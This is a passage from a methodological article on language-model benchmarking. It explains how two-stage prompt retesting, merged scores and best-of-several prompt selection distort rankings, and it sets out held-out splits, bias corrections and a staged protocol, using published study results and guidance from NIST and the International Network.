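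For current models, the retest can keep the same prompt and vary only the reasoning effort. Qwen3 has a switch that turns reasoning on or off, while other models offer several levels, such as low, medium and high. This is a cleaner experiment than a CoT retest because the wording, examples and answer format don't change between runs. Results for each level should include the number of reasoning tokens used and the share of answers cut off at the token limit. Names like "high" have no common meaning across providers, and a higher level can lower a score because the model reaches the token limit before finishing its answer.

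If an evaluator raises the effort level only for tasks with poor results, gains can still come from chance, so the evaluator also needs to rerun those tasks at the original level.

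## How a two-stage score distorts comparisons between tasks and models

After the retest, an evaluator has two scores for each weak task and one for each strong task. Merging them into a single figure means comparing tasks that the model answered under different prompts. When several models are tested, each has its own set of weak tasks, so the models also get different prompts on the same task. This can produce a ranking that neither the plain prompt nor the better one would produce if every model received it.

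### The merged score as a formula

Suppose task i has weight wᵢ, and the weights of all the tasks add up to 1. Let pᵢ be the model's score on that task with the plain prompt, qᵢ its score with the retest prompt, and c the cut-off. Then:

merged score = Σ wᵢpᵢ over tasks with pᵢ ≥ c, plus Σ wᵢqᵢ over tasks with pᵢ < c

A uniform protocol uses one prompt for every task, so the total score is Σ wᵢpᵢ or Σ wᵢqᵢ. An evaluator can also run both prompts on every task and keep the higher score for each, which gives Σ wᵢ max(pᵢ, qᵢ). The winner's curse biases this total upwards, but the procedure is the same for every task.

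The merged score jumps at the cut-off. Suppose the retest prompt adds eight points to any model's score on some task, and the cut-off is 60%. A model that scores 59% on the first pass is retested and ends up with 67%, while a model that scores 66% is not retested and keeps that score. The first model now leads by one point, although it would trail by seven if both got the same prompt. A model just below the cut-off can overtake any model above the cut-off whose first-pass lead is smaller than the gain from the retest.

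Some evaluators keep the better of the two scores on a weak task so that the retest can't lower the score. Strong tasks keep their first score because nobody retests them, so the evaluator never learns whether the second prompt would have raised or lowered it. A prompt that helps half the tasks and hurts the other half equally could therefore look like a pure improvement.

### Six models under five prompts

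*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) ran every prompt on every task, so its results show what a tiered test would have missed. The Stanford University team tested six models on seven benchmarks, each with between 308 and 1,000 test items. Three benchmarks were general: GPQA, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU). Four were medical. In MedCalc-Bench the model calculates a value from a patient's notes, in Medec it looks for errors in clinical text, and in HeadQA and MedBullets it answers exam-style questions.

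The baseline was the plain zero-shot prompt from HELM, Stanford's widely used evaluation framework. The second method put the same instruction into the template of DSPy, a programming framework for building and tuning prompts. The third used that template and also asked for step-by-step reasoning. The last two were automatic optimisers that used only training data. One searched for the best set of up to three solved examples, and the other did the same and also tuned the wording of the instruction.

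Models gained an average of about six percentage points over the baseline when each used its best method. OpenAI's o3-mini, the only reasoning model, gained 2.3 points, and Qwen3 4B, the smallest model, gained 12.6. Most of the average gain came from asking for reasoning. Across all models and benchmarks, accuracy was 61.4% with the DSPy template alone, 66.2% with the request for reasoning, and 66.3% with the optimisers, whose prompts were more than 1,500 tokens longer.

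Giving each model its best prompt changed the ranking on five of the seven benchmarks. Aali and colleagues identified the best prompts from the test scores, so the best scores partly reflect luck. But in their published scores, the order also changes on five benchmarks if every model gets the reasoning prompt. Some of these changes mean little. On MedCalc-Bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet overtook o3-mini by 35.3% to 34.7%, and both scores have a 95% margin of error of three points. The change on GSM8K is clearer, because GPT-4o went from three points behind Gemini 2.0 Flash to more than six ahead, with margins of error of only about two points.

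The researchers ran each prompt once, so the margins of error reflect only the choice of test items. They also capped the models' output at under 200 tokens, which is short for a chain of thought and may have reduced some of the gains.

### What a 60% cut-off would have done

The next table simulates a tiered test using the scores published by Aali and colleagues, who did not run one themselves. The calculation uses the HELM prompt as the first pass and the reasoning prompt as the retest, sets the cut-off at 60%, and weights the seven benchmarks equally.

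| Model | Benchmarks retested | Plain prompt on all | Merged score | Reasoning prompt on all | Better of the two on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2 | 70.9% | 72.2% | 72.7% | 72.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 | 64.8% | 67.5% | 69.4% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3 | 61.4% | 63.7% | 66.2% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 61.0% | 63.4% | 65.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 | 57.2% | 62.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
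| Qwen3 4B | 5 | 47.8% | 57.2% | 59.0% | 59.0% |

The models rank in the same order in every column, so two-stage scoring doesn't affect the overall ranking, but the gaps between models are less reliable. Qwen3 4B fell below the cut-off on five benchmarks and got 84% of the gain it would have had with the reasoning prompt on every benchmark, while Gemini 2.0 Flash got 48% of its gain. This left Qwen 6.6 points behind Gemini, a smaller gap than under either uniform protocol (13.6 points with the plain prompt and 7.2 with the reasoning prompt). The difference between 6.6 and 7.2 is negligible, since each average has a margin of error of more than three points.

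On a single benchmark the damage can be much greater, as the scores on MMLU-Pro show.

| Model | Plain prompt | Reasoning prompt | Merged, cut-off 60% | Merged, cut-off 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 77.1% | 76.2% | 77.1% | 77.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3% | 79.7% | 76.3% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66.1% | 75.3% | 66.1% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.7% | 68.5% | 64.7% | 68.5% |
| GPT-4o | 62.2% | 67.6% | 62.2% | 67.6% |
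| Qwen3 4B | 44.9% | 66.2% | 66.2% | 66.2% |

With a 60% cut-off, only Qwen3 4B scores low enough to be retested with the reasoning prompt. Its score rises to 66.2%, which puts it above Llama 3.3 70B, whose plain-prompt score of 64.7% stands. But Llama does better when both models get the same prompt, by almost 20 points with the plain prompt and by 68.5% to 66.2% with the reasoning prompt. Qwen ranks last of the six models under either prompt but third in the merged ranking.

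Each of these scores has a margin of error of about three points, so Qwen's lead over Llama in the merged ranking and its deficit with the reasoning prompt could both be due to chance. Gemini 2.0 Flash scores nine points higher than Qwen when both are asked to reason, which is well beyond the margin of error, yet the two are level in the merged scores.

Raising the cut-off to 65% puts Llama back ahead of Qwen but misranks Gemini. Llama and GPT-4o now get the reasoning prompt as well, while Gemini scores 1.1 points too high to get it. Gemini therefore drops to last place, although it is third under both uniform protocols. Any cut-off can distort the ranking if some models fall on each side of it and the prompt makes a large difference.

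The cut-off would also have excluded GPT-4o's largest gain. The reasoning prompt raised the model's GSM8K score by 9.6 points, from 81.1% to 90.7%, but 81.1% was too high to trigger a retest. Scores on the three benchmarks that a tiered test would have retested rose by less: 7.8 points on MedCalc-Bench, 7.0 on GPQA and 1.5 on Medec. The margins of error on those scores range from about 2.5 points on MedCalc-Bench to almost 5 on GPQA, so the Medec gain could be zero.

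On MedBullets, a few questions could have changed which models qualified for a retest. Only Qwen, at 41.9%, would have qualified, and its score would have risen to 52.6%. Llama scored 60.7%, just above the 60% cutoff, but with 308 questions its margin of error is 5.5 points, so another equally good set of questions could easily have put it below. Llama stays ahead of Qwen in the merged scores, but its lead is only 8.1 points, compared with 18.8 when both get the plain prompt and 13.3 when both get the reasoning prompt. Across the whole study, 60% falls within the margin of error for nine of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark.

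The same thing happens between two tasks for one model. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 9.6 points higher on MedBullets than on GPQA with the plain prompt, and 11.6 points higher with the reasoning prompt. The merged results use its reasoning-prompt score for GPQA and its plain-prompt score for MedBullets, which shrinks the difference to 3.8 points. Someone using those results to decide where the model needs work would conclude that it handles the two tasks about equally well.

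A tiered test can also hide losses. The more elaborate of the two optimisers raised Llama's scores on GPQA, MedCalc-Bench and Medec by 9 to 12 points, but lowered its MMLU-Pro score from 64.7% to 56.5%. A tiered test that used this optimiser for the retest would have shown the three gains but missed the loss, because it would not have retested MMLU-Pro.

All six models are now well behind the leading ones. Models that reason by default usually gain less from being asked to reason, so the distortion should be smaller in a test of reasoning models only. It is likely to be largest when a test mixes models with and without built-in reasoning, or small models with large ones.

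### How far a change of prompt can move a ranking

Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), from Stanford and the software company SAP, measured how much model rankings change when each model gets its own prompt. In *Optimization before Evaluation*, they used a program to rewrite the instructions separately for each of five models, on three public datasets and five from SAP's own business. They compared the rankings before and after with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.23. When the program also chose solved examples, which was tested only on the public datasets, the average was 0.36.

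The models' scores were close to begin with, which helps explain why these figures make rankings look almost arbitrary. On GSM8K, the first scores ranged from 80.7% to 85.0%, and with 300 test questions, each had a standard error of about two points. Much of the initial order was therefore probably due to chance. The researchers also did not repeat the optimisation to see how much the results varied.

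Some individual gains were far too large to be due to chance, and not all of them started from low scores. A model with 8 billion parameters went from 81.3% to 93.0% on GSM8K, which moved it from joint third place to first. In one of the examples that Sadjoli and colleagues print, the model correctly calculated that 91 trees were left, but it ended with a sentence about having 91 trees "after 10 years", and the parser took the last number, 10, as its answer. The new instructions told the model to put its final answer at the end. On OpenbookQA, a set of elementary science questions, one model scored 66.4% while the other four scored at least 95%. Rewritten instructions raised its score to 96.8%. A fixed cut-off of 60% would have missed both cases, but a comparison with the other models would have flagged the second.

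A tiered test would have caught a third case. One model scored 24.6% at extracting data from delivery notes because it often returned empty values, and new instructions raised its score to 73.1%.

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, studied how much someone could change a ranking of six embedding models by favouring one of them. Embedding models turn texts into lists of numbers so that a program can find passages with similar meanings. For each of 11 datasets, they wrote about 40 reasonable prompts with the help of language models. If one model got its best prompt and the others got their worst, any of the six could reach first place, including the one that normally came last.

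Nobody could do that on a public leaderboard, where developers choose prompts only for their own models. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen therefore also gave one model its best prompt and left the others with the default. This is closer to a tiered test, in which a weak model gets a better prompt while stronger ones keep the plain one. The effect was much smaller. The two leading models stayed on top whichever model got its best prompt. Across repeated resamples of the datasets and prompts, the smallest model's average rank improved from 5.6 to 4.2. The paper's main text reports that a larger model climbed from fifth to third place, but its average rank across the resamples only improved from 4.1 to 3.9.

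Results from *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, are more reassuring. It tested 15 models with generic, standard and more specific prompts. The overall score of a typical model varied by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 14% of the 0.242 that separated the models. Strong models stayed clearly ahead of weak ones, but rankings under different prompts had an average tau of only 0.68 because many mid-range models were so close that a change of 0.01 or 0.02 moved them several places. Close scores could also explain some of the more dramatic reports, such as the finding by Alzahrani and colleagues, cited by Vera Zúñiga, that neutral reformatting moved models by up to eight places on a leaderboard. Changes in rank are hard to interpret without the scores.

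### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 on MMLU

The best-known dispute over mismatched prompts began in December 2023, when Google announced its Gemini models. Google's technical report, *Gemini*, gave the largest model, Gemini Ultra, a score of 90.04% on MMLU, above the 89.8% estimated for human experts. The report listed the previous best result as 86.4%, which GPT-4 had scored with five solved examples and a single answer. Gemini Ultra instead wrote 32 chains of thought for each question. If enough of them agreed, the majority answer counted. Otherwise, the model used the answer it gave without any reasoning.

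The report's own table and the appendix to *Gemini* (2023) contain the figures for a fair comparison.

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| One direct answer | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| 32 chains of thought, majority answer | 85.0% | about 87.3% |
| 32 chains of thought, with the fallback | 90.0% | 87.3% |

GPT-4 was ahead or level under three of the four methods, and Gemini Ultra led only under the last, which Google had devised. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the standard error at these scores is roughly 0.3 points. The differences are too large to be chance, except for the near-tie on direct answers. Google had used other questions to tune the required level of agreement separately for each model, including GPT-4, so the comparison in the last row is reasonable. It puts Gemini Ultra ahead by 2.7 points. The mismatched pair gave a lead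 of 3.6 points and didn't show that GPT-4 was 2.7 points ahead with the usual prompt.

Google's launch post also used the mismatched pair, as The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why Are People Bashing Google Gemini if It’s Better Than GPT-4?* pointed out. The Decoder reported that Microsoft responded within about a week with a GPT-4 score of 90.10%, obtained with its own complex prompting method, Medprompt+. Prompting alone had thus raised GPT-4 3.7 points above its five-example score, more than the gap between the two models in any row of the table.

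Google chose its comparison after seeing the scores, whereas a tiered test assigns prompts by a rule. Either way, readers see one model's score from an elaborate prompt beside another's from a simple one. If the rule is published, they can at least tell which kind of prompt produced each score.

### Fixed prompts or tuned prompts

Researchers disagree about whether compared models should share one prompt or each have a prompt tuned to it. One argument for a shared prompt is that developers should aim for models that work without "model-specific incantations". Aali and colleagues quote this phrase from HELM's creators, who chose simple, generic prompts for that reason. Using a shared prompt also takes less work than tuning one for each model.

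Sadjoli and colleagues object that companies don't use models this way. A business building a product will adjust its prompt for each model it considers, so it needs to know how well each model does with its adjusted prompt. A shared prompt can hide the best choice, as it did with the 8-billion-parameter model on GSM8K.

But a tuned score depends on the tuning method as well as the model, and the method can fail. On GSM8K, one of SAP's five models scored 92.7% with randomly chosen examples and 82.3% after the tuning program optimised its prompt. The program also relied on GPT-4o to suggest improvements, and GPT-4o's suggestions may suit some models better than others. Aali and colleagues warn that their findings could encourage people to game leaderboards through their choice of prompts, unless evaluators standardise the types of prompt and report how much searching they did.

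The two sides are mostly answering different questions. A shared prompt shows which model does best when used in one particular way. Tuned prompts show which does best after a given amount of work, provided that every model gets the same amount. In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues similarly match the measure to the user, suggesting the average score over many wordings for developers who want a robust model, and the score with the best wording for someone choosing a model for one task. The choice of measure can affect how models compare. On a set of simple language tasks, models based on Meta's LLaMA did about as well as those based on Google's T5 when each model had its best wording, but worse on average. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), an Italian benchmark, avoids the choice by reporting the highest score, the average and a combination of the two.

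The International Network's guidance similarly recommends always using the same scoring criteria and graders for every model, but says the need for identical prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the evaluation. This is sensible, but identical scoring isn't always neutral. The parser that took the last number in each answer applied the same rule to every model, yet it penalised the one that tended to end with a full sentence.

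A merged score fits neither purpose, because the amount of prompt work each model receives depends on how badly it did. It does suit a company that needs, say, 60% accuracy on each of several tasks and will improve a prompt only where the plain one falls short. The merged score predicts the accuracy that company would end up with, and the cut-off corresponds to the accuracy it needs. The score would still be a poor basis for ranking models, because the company would have stopped working on some prompts that could still be improved.

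For most comparisons between models, the better default is to test every model with the same few prompts. Two prompts, one plain and one that asks for reasoning, would have revealed nearly everything in the Stanford results, because the optimisers added little on average. Tuning each model makes sense when choosing one for a product, provided each gets an equal budget and the final score comes from questions not used in tuning.

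### Reporting both rounds

Evaluators who test in stages can prevent most of the confusion by publishing the scores from both rounds for every task. The table below shows both rounds for Llama 3.3 70B, with scores and 95% margins from the Stanford study.

| Benchmark | Items | Below 60%? | First pass | Same instruction, new template | New template, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | No | 64.7% ± 3.0 | 62.7% ± 3.0 | 68.5% ± 2.9 |
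| GPQA | 446 | Yes | 40.4% ± 4.5 | 55.8% ± 4.7 | 55.8% ± 4.7 |
| GSM8K | 1,000 | No | 85.1% ± 2.2 | 86.8% ± 2.1 | 89.0% ± 2.0 |
| MedCalc-Bench | 1,000 | Yes | 11.3% ± 2.0 | 9.9% ± 1.9 | 22.5% ± 2.6 |
| Medec | 597 | Yes | 52.9% ± 4.0 | 53.6% ± 4.0 | 60.1% ± 4.0 |
| HeadQA | 1,000 | No | 85.4% ± 2.3 | 81.7% ± 2.4 | 85.9% ± 2.2 |
| MedBullets | 308 | No | 60.7% ± 5.5 | 63.6% ± 5.5 | 65.9% ± 5.5 |
| Average | | | 57.2% | 59.2% | 64.0% |

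The extra middle column separates the effect of the new template from the effect of asking for reasoning. On GPQA, Llama gained 15.4 points between the first pass and the reasoning prompt, all of it from the new template. Readers who saw only those two scores would credit the gain to reasoning. Similarly, o3-mini rose from 57.6% to 66.6% on GPQA with the template alone and scored 66.4% with the request for reasoning. On MedCalc-Bench, the template did not improve Llama's score, but the request for reasoning doubled it.

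If the evaluator has not run the second prompt on a strong task, the corresponding table cell should read "not run", because copying the first-pass score into it would suggest that the second prompt made no difference. Readers can compare models within any column where every model has a score. Any merged score belongs below the table, with the cut-off and the number of tasks retested for each model.

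An evaluator can also make the retest scores comparable between models by retesting all of them on any task where at least one falls below the cut-off. In the Stanford data, this rule would require 30 retests, compared with 18 when tasks are selected separately for each model and 42 for a full second round. Qwen and Llama would both get the reasoning prompt on MMLU-Pro, and Llama would keep its lead. The rule would still skip GSM8K, where all six models scored above 80% on the first pass, so it would miss GPT-4o's gain of 9.6 points.

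## Choosing among retest prompts without inflating the score

Evaluators who retest a weak task often try several prompts and report the best score. That score tends to be too high because the top prompt probably did well partly by chance, a bias known as the winner's curse. A single prompt fixed in advance avoids this bias. An evaluator who tries several has to choose the prompt on one set of items and score it on another, or correct the score statistically.

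### Three equally good prompts

Suppose a weak category has 50 items and the model's true accuracy is 70% with each of three prompts. Each measured score has a standard error of 6.5 points, so the three might come out at 64%, 70% and 76%. An evaluator who reports the highest score, 76%, would overstate the model's accuracy by 6 points.

If the errors are independent, the highest of three scores is on average 0.846 standard errors, or about 5.5 points here, above the true accuracy. The evaluator will therefore report 75.5% on average. The bias grows to about 10 points with ten equally good prompts and about 12 with 20.

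In practice the errors are usually correlated, because all the prompts face the same items and some items are hard under any wording. For k equally good prompts with true accuracy p on n items:

bias ≈ aₖ × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √(1 − ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the scores of any two prompts, and aₖ is 0.564 for two prompts, 0.846 for three and 1.539 for ten. The table gives the bias for three prompts at 70% accuracy.

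| Items | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.5 points | 3.9 points | 2.5 points |
| 200 | 2.7 points | 1.9 points | 1.2 points |
| 1,000 | 1.2 points | 0.9 points | 0.5 points |

An evaluator can estimate ρ by checking how often two prompts both succeed or both fail on the same item. The pattern Wang found in repeated runs of one prompt implies a correlation of 0.5, and changing the prompt would normally lower it.

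The bias is also smaller when one prompt is more accurate than the others, because chance then has less influence on which prompt scores highest. With two prompts at 70% true accuracy, 50 items and independent errors, the higher score is 3.7 points too high on average. If one prompt's true accuracy is 80% instead, the winning prompt's score exceeds its own true accuracy by about 1.7 points on average.

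### Two biases in one retest

The winner's curse adds to the gain that chance produces when evaluators select weak tasks. In the earlier example of 20 equally difficult categories, those below the 65% cut-off averaged 61.3% on the first pass, although the model's true accuracy was 70%. If the evaluator tries three new prompts on each and keeps the best, these categories will average 75.5% even if no prompt is better than the plain one. Regression to the mean accounts for 8.7 points of this apparent 14.2-point gain, and the winner's curse accounts for the other 5.5. The merged score for the whole benchmark rises from 70% to about 73%.

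Repeating the plain prompt once reveals only part of this bias. The repeat averages 70%, so the new prompts still seem to add 5.5 points. A fairer control is to run the plain prompt three times and keep its best score too. That removes all of the bias in this example because every run is independent. Real models usually answer a repeated prompt more consistently than a changed one, so for them this control would remove only part of the bias.

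Choosing one prompt for all the weak categories also reduces the bias. With four or five categories, the choice uses about 220 items, and the bias falls to 2.6 points.

### Tuned prompts and the SIREN estimator

Programs that tune prompts automatically may try dozens of candidates, which makes the problem worse. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, studied it with 11 open-weight models on the mathematics and law questions in MMLU-Pro. Two tuning programs, random search and DSPy, generated candidate prompts from a small training set, with budgets from 500,000 to 6.5 million tokens. The researchers then compared several ways of turning the same shortlist of prompts into a reported score, using a separate pool of items. Their own method, SIREN, works as follows:

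1. Freeze the shortlist when tuning ends, so that no new prompts can enter.
2. Split the separate pool at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
3. Measure each prompt's accuracy s on the scoring half and give the prompt a weight proportional to exp(s/τ). The setting τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores.
4. Measure each prompt's accuracy on the held-out half and take the average using those weights.
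5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new random splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.
6. Estimate the margin of error with a bootstrap, which simulates drawing a different pool by randomly reweighting the items, here 2,000 times. The calculation allows for an item's effect on the weights as well as on the held-out scores, and does not require rerunning the tuning program.

The next table shows how far three methods were from the researchers' reference value. Each row is an average over 44 combinations of model and budget. "Best on full pool" is the usual practice of scoring every prompt on all the items and reporting the highest score. "Winner on held-out half" picks the best prompt on one half of the items, scores it on the other half, and averages the results over ten splits.

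| Subject and tuning program | Best on full pool | Winner on held-out half | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

The excess was largest for mathematics with random search and the smallest budget, averaging 5.2 points. But these figures overstate the winner's curse, because the reference value is what SIREN's own weighting rule would give over 100,000 random splits of the same scores, rather than the true accuracy of the winning prompt. SIREN was therefore bound to come close to it.

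The weighting rule also gives better prompts only slightly more weight. The experiments set τ to 1, which gives prompts scoring 60% and 70% weights of 47.5% and 52.5%. The reference is therefore close to a plain average of the shortlist, and a prompt that really is better than that average looks biased. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the differences for the other methods reflect both estimation error and differences between reporting rules, and they compare each method with its own target in an appendix.

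The held-out winner gives a better estimate of the inflation because it is scored on items that weren't used to choose it. Its scores are 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than those in the "best on full pool" column. This difference probably overstates the inflation slightly, because choosing with only half the items yields slightly worse prompts.

The distinction matters for Yi-1.5, which scored 19.6% in mathematics with its default prompt. After DSPy tuned the prompt with 1.5 million tokens, the best prompt scored 21.4% on the full pool, the held-out winner 21.1% and SIREN 19.3%. The study counts the first two of these results as wrongly favouring the tuned prompt. Yet someone planning to use the winning prompt would care about the 21.1%, which suggests that tuning helped.

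The held-out winner's score is therefore more useful for a tiered test that ends with one chosen prompt. SIREN with a smaller τ would come close to that score. With τ at 0.02, the 70% prompt would get more than 99% of the weight. But margins of error are less reliable when the rule picks a single winner from nearly tied prompts. In the researchers' simulations, the intervals contained the target as little as 89.8% of the time, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% for the gentler weighting.

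### The same bias on leaderboards

The highest of many noisy scores is likely to be too high, even without any tuning. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated this effect, known as the winner's curse, on 14 public benchmarks and found that the leading score was too high by between 0.09 and 3.86 points, and by more than a point on seven of them.

Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, on which they compared 173 entries. Two tied for first place with 79.2%, and the correction lowers both to 78.3%, an estimated inflation of 0.9 points. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those rises were smaller than the estimated inflation. The ranking is also uncertain. In simulated reruns, the two leaders came first 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third-placed model 26.4%. The researchers could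 not separate the top 13 models with the data, so they put them all in the top tier.

To estimate the inflation, Xu and colleagues drew 268 tasks at random from the benchmark's 500, allowing repeats, and ranked all the models on them. They then measured how far the winner's score on those tasks exceeded the same model's score on all 500. They did this 5,000 times, averaged the excess and scaled it down because the full benchmark has more tasks. They drew fewer than 500 tasks each time because the ordinary bootstrap, which draws as many as the benchmark contains, is unreliable when the leaders are nearly tied.

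To check the correction, they chose the winner on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored it on the other half. It reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. The same calculation would work for prompts instead of models, but its guarantees hold for large numbers of tasks, and a weak category may have only 50.

Adding tasks reduces the bias, but slowly. If the leading prompts are equally good, the bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks. Reducing it from 0.9 points to 0.5 on SWE-bench Verified would take about 1,620 tasks instead of 500.

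### Separate items for tuning and scoring

The simplest remedy is to choose the prompt on some items and report its score on others. The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls failure to do this "one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation". It recommends dividing the items into three sets with no overlap:

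- an exploratory set of perhaps 2 to 5 items, for trying things by hand and reading the answers
- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, for comparing prompts and settings
- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, for the final score only

Evaluators should not look at the evaluation set while tuning. If they change the prompt after a disappointing final score and run the evaluation set again, they are using it as another tuning set, and the score is biased again.

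The percentages in the guidance are a rule of thumb. According to a footnote, the absolute number of exploratory and tuning items usually matters more, so a very large benchmark doesn't need 70% of its items for tuning. For small categories, the size of the evaluation set is a bigger problem.

### What the split costs in a small category

The table applies these proportions to categories of 30 and 50 items, and to four categories of 50 pooled. The standard errors assume 70% accuracy.

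| Items | Exploratory | Tuning | Final | Standard error of final score | Smallest gain that could be significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 21 | 7 | 17.3 points | 6 of 7 items |
| 50 | 3 | 35 | 12 | 13.2 points | 6 of 12 items |
| 200 (four categories) | 5 | 145 | 50 | 6.5 points | 6 of 50 items |

The last column uses a sign test, which counts only the items whose result differs between the plain and the new prompt. If the prompts are equally good, each difference is equally likely to favor either one. Five corrections with no losses would then not be enough to rule out chance at the usual 5% level (p = 0.063), but six would be (p = 0.031). A model with 60% accuracy fails only about five of 12 items, so even a prompt that corrected every error would usually not produce a significant result. With 50 final items, the model would make about 20 errors, so the test could detect a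 real improvement.

For a single small category, the split can add more error than it removes. Reporting the best of three equally good prompts on all 50 items gives a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 7 points, including the bias, while an unbiased score on 12 items has a typical error of 13. Averaging over many categories reduces the noise but not the upward bias, so in this example the split gives more accurate averages for more than about five categories.

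Evaluators with small categories have several ways to avoid this choice:

- **Fix one retest prompt in advance.** With nothing to choose, there is no need for a tuning set, and all 50 items can count towards the score. For a category of 30 items this is usually the best option.
- **Tune on other data.** A benchmark's training set, or a similar benchmark, can supply the tuning items, as in the Stanford study.
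- **Report the average of the prompts.** The average of three prompts fixed in advance has no winner's curse, and the evaluator can still publish the three scores beside it. It does not estimate the best prompt's accuracy.
- **Pool similar categories.** The evaluator chooses one prompt for all of them and reports one gain. This works best when the tasks have the same form, such as several medical specialties with identical question formats, and it hides any category in which the prompt did harm. The grouping should follow the subject matter and be fixed before the scores are in.
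- **Write new items.** These can serve as the final set, leaving all the old ones for tuning. New items may be easier or harder than the old ones, so the plain prompt has to run on them too.

Evaluators can also rotate the halves, as in the held-out method above, using each item to choose a prompt in some splits and to score one in others. This makes fuller use of the data, but the chosen prompt may differ between splits, so the average score measures the selection procedure rather than any one prompt.

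### The British and American guidance

The UK AI Security Institute's elicitation checklist also addresses the risk of mixing tuning and test data. According to the institute's summary, researchers using it should set a suitable baseline, decide on the type of analysis, run a pilot study and avoid data leakage. They report negative results as well as positive ones, so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments.

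But researchers following the checklist should also try every prompt technique that could help, including chain of thought. The institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute would have. That is a good reason to search widely, but a wider search makes a separate evaluation set more important, since each additional prompt is another chance for a lucky score.

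In the United States, NIST's draft AI 800-2 covers automated benchmark tests more broadly. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes four principles in the draft for designing a test protocol: comparability, external validity (whether results carry over to real use), cost control and performance optimisation. In the draft, NIST also covers sensitivity analyses and asks evaluators to qualify their claims and consider publishing results for individual items.

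The Princeton researchers object that the draft treats the number of runs per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and they ran each task five times in their own study of 14 models. In a tiered test, averaging several runs would reduce the winner's curse but not remove it, because one prompt may still happen to suit those 50 items.

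As of early December 2026, NIST does not appear to have published a final version of AI 800-2. The International Network's July guidance still links to the January draft. In a notice from 24 November, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST requests comments until 22 February on another initial draft, which covers a related subject.

### Testing several categories at once

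Separate data removes the bias from choosing a prompt, but an evaluator who tests many categories can still find gains by luck. If a new prompt makes no difference in any of five categories, and each is tested independently at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is about 23%. Testing three prompts in each category means 15 tests, which would raise the chance to about 54% if they were all independent.

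The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the five needs a p-value below 1%. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real gains. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by five, the next with 5% divided by four, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. With p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.030, 0.20 and 0.60, it accepts the first two, since 0.012 is below 0.0125, and stops at the third. Bonferroni accepts only the first.

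Neither method makes the estimated gains smaller. If the evaluator then highlights the category with the largest gain, that figure again tends to overstate the true gain (the winner's curse), even on held-out items. Naming one pooled comparison in advance as the main result avoids both problems.

### A staged protocol

The following procedure keeps the two rounds of a tiered test but protects the final score from both biases.

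1. Before testing the model, write down the cut-off, the full list of retest prompts, the rule for choosing among them and the main comparison. The International Network's guidance recommends going further and drafting the report of results in advance. Work out how many final items would be needed to detect a gain worth knowing about.
2. Split the items at random within each category before the first pass. If a category is too small to split, pool it with similar ones or fix a single retest prompt for it.
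3. Use the exploratory items to check the parser, the token limit and the answer format, then freeze these settings.
4. Run the plain prompt on the tuning items and apply the cut-off to those scores alone. A category that was unlucky on the tuning items has no reason to be unlucky on the final ones.
5. Run the listed prompts on the tuning items of the weak categories, along with a fresh repeat of the plain prompt. Choose one prompt for all of these categories together, and keep the plain one if nothing beats it.
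6. Open the final set once. Run the plain and the chosen prompt on all of it, at the same time and on the same model version. This includes both controls, because it provides a plain baseline for the weak categories and shows what the new prompt does to the strong ones.
7. Calculate the gain item by item, with a margin of error. Apply Holm's method to any claims about individual categories.
8. Report every prompt tried, including the discarded ones, with its tuning score and the number of items behind it. Give both final scores for every category and keep any merged score separate.

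With 20 categories of 50 items, the split might be 5 items for exploration, 700 for tuning and 295 for the final score. If five categories are weak and the evaluator tries three new prompts, the first pass takes 700 answers, the retest another 700 and the final comparison 590, for a total of 1,990. Giving all 1,000 items two fixed prompts takes 2,000 answers and leaves every item available for scoring. Staged testing is therefore worthwhile mainly when nobody knows in advance which prompt to use.

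## What a gain or a failure shows about latent ability

A gain that holds up on fresh items is real, but it doesn't show what the model could do beforehand. The new prompt may have elicited an ability that the plain prompt didn't, or it may have supplied something the model lacked, such as a method or a hint. A failed retest is also hard to interpret, since another prompt might have worked.

### Competence and performance

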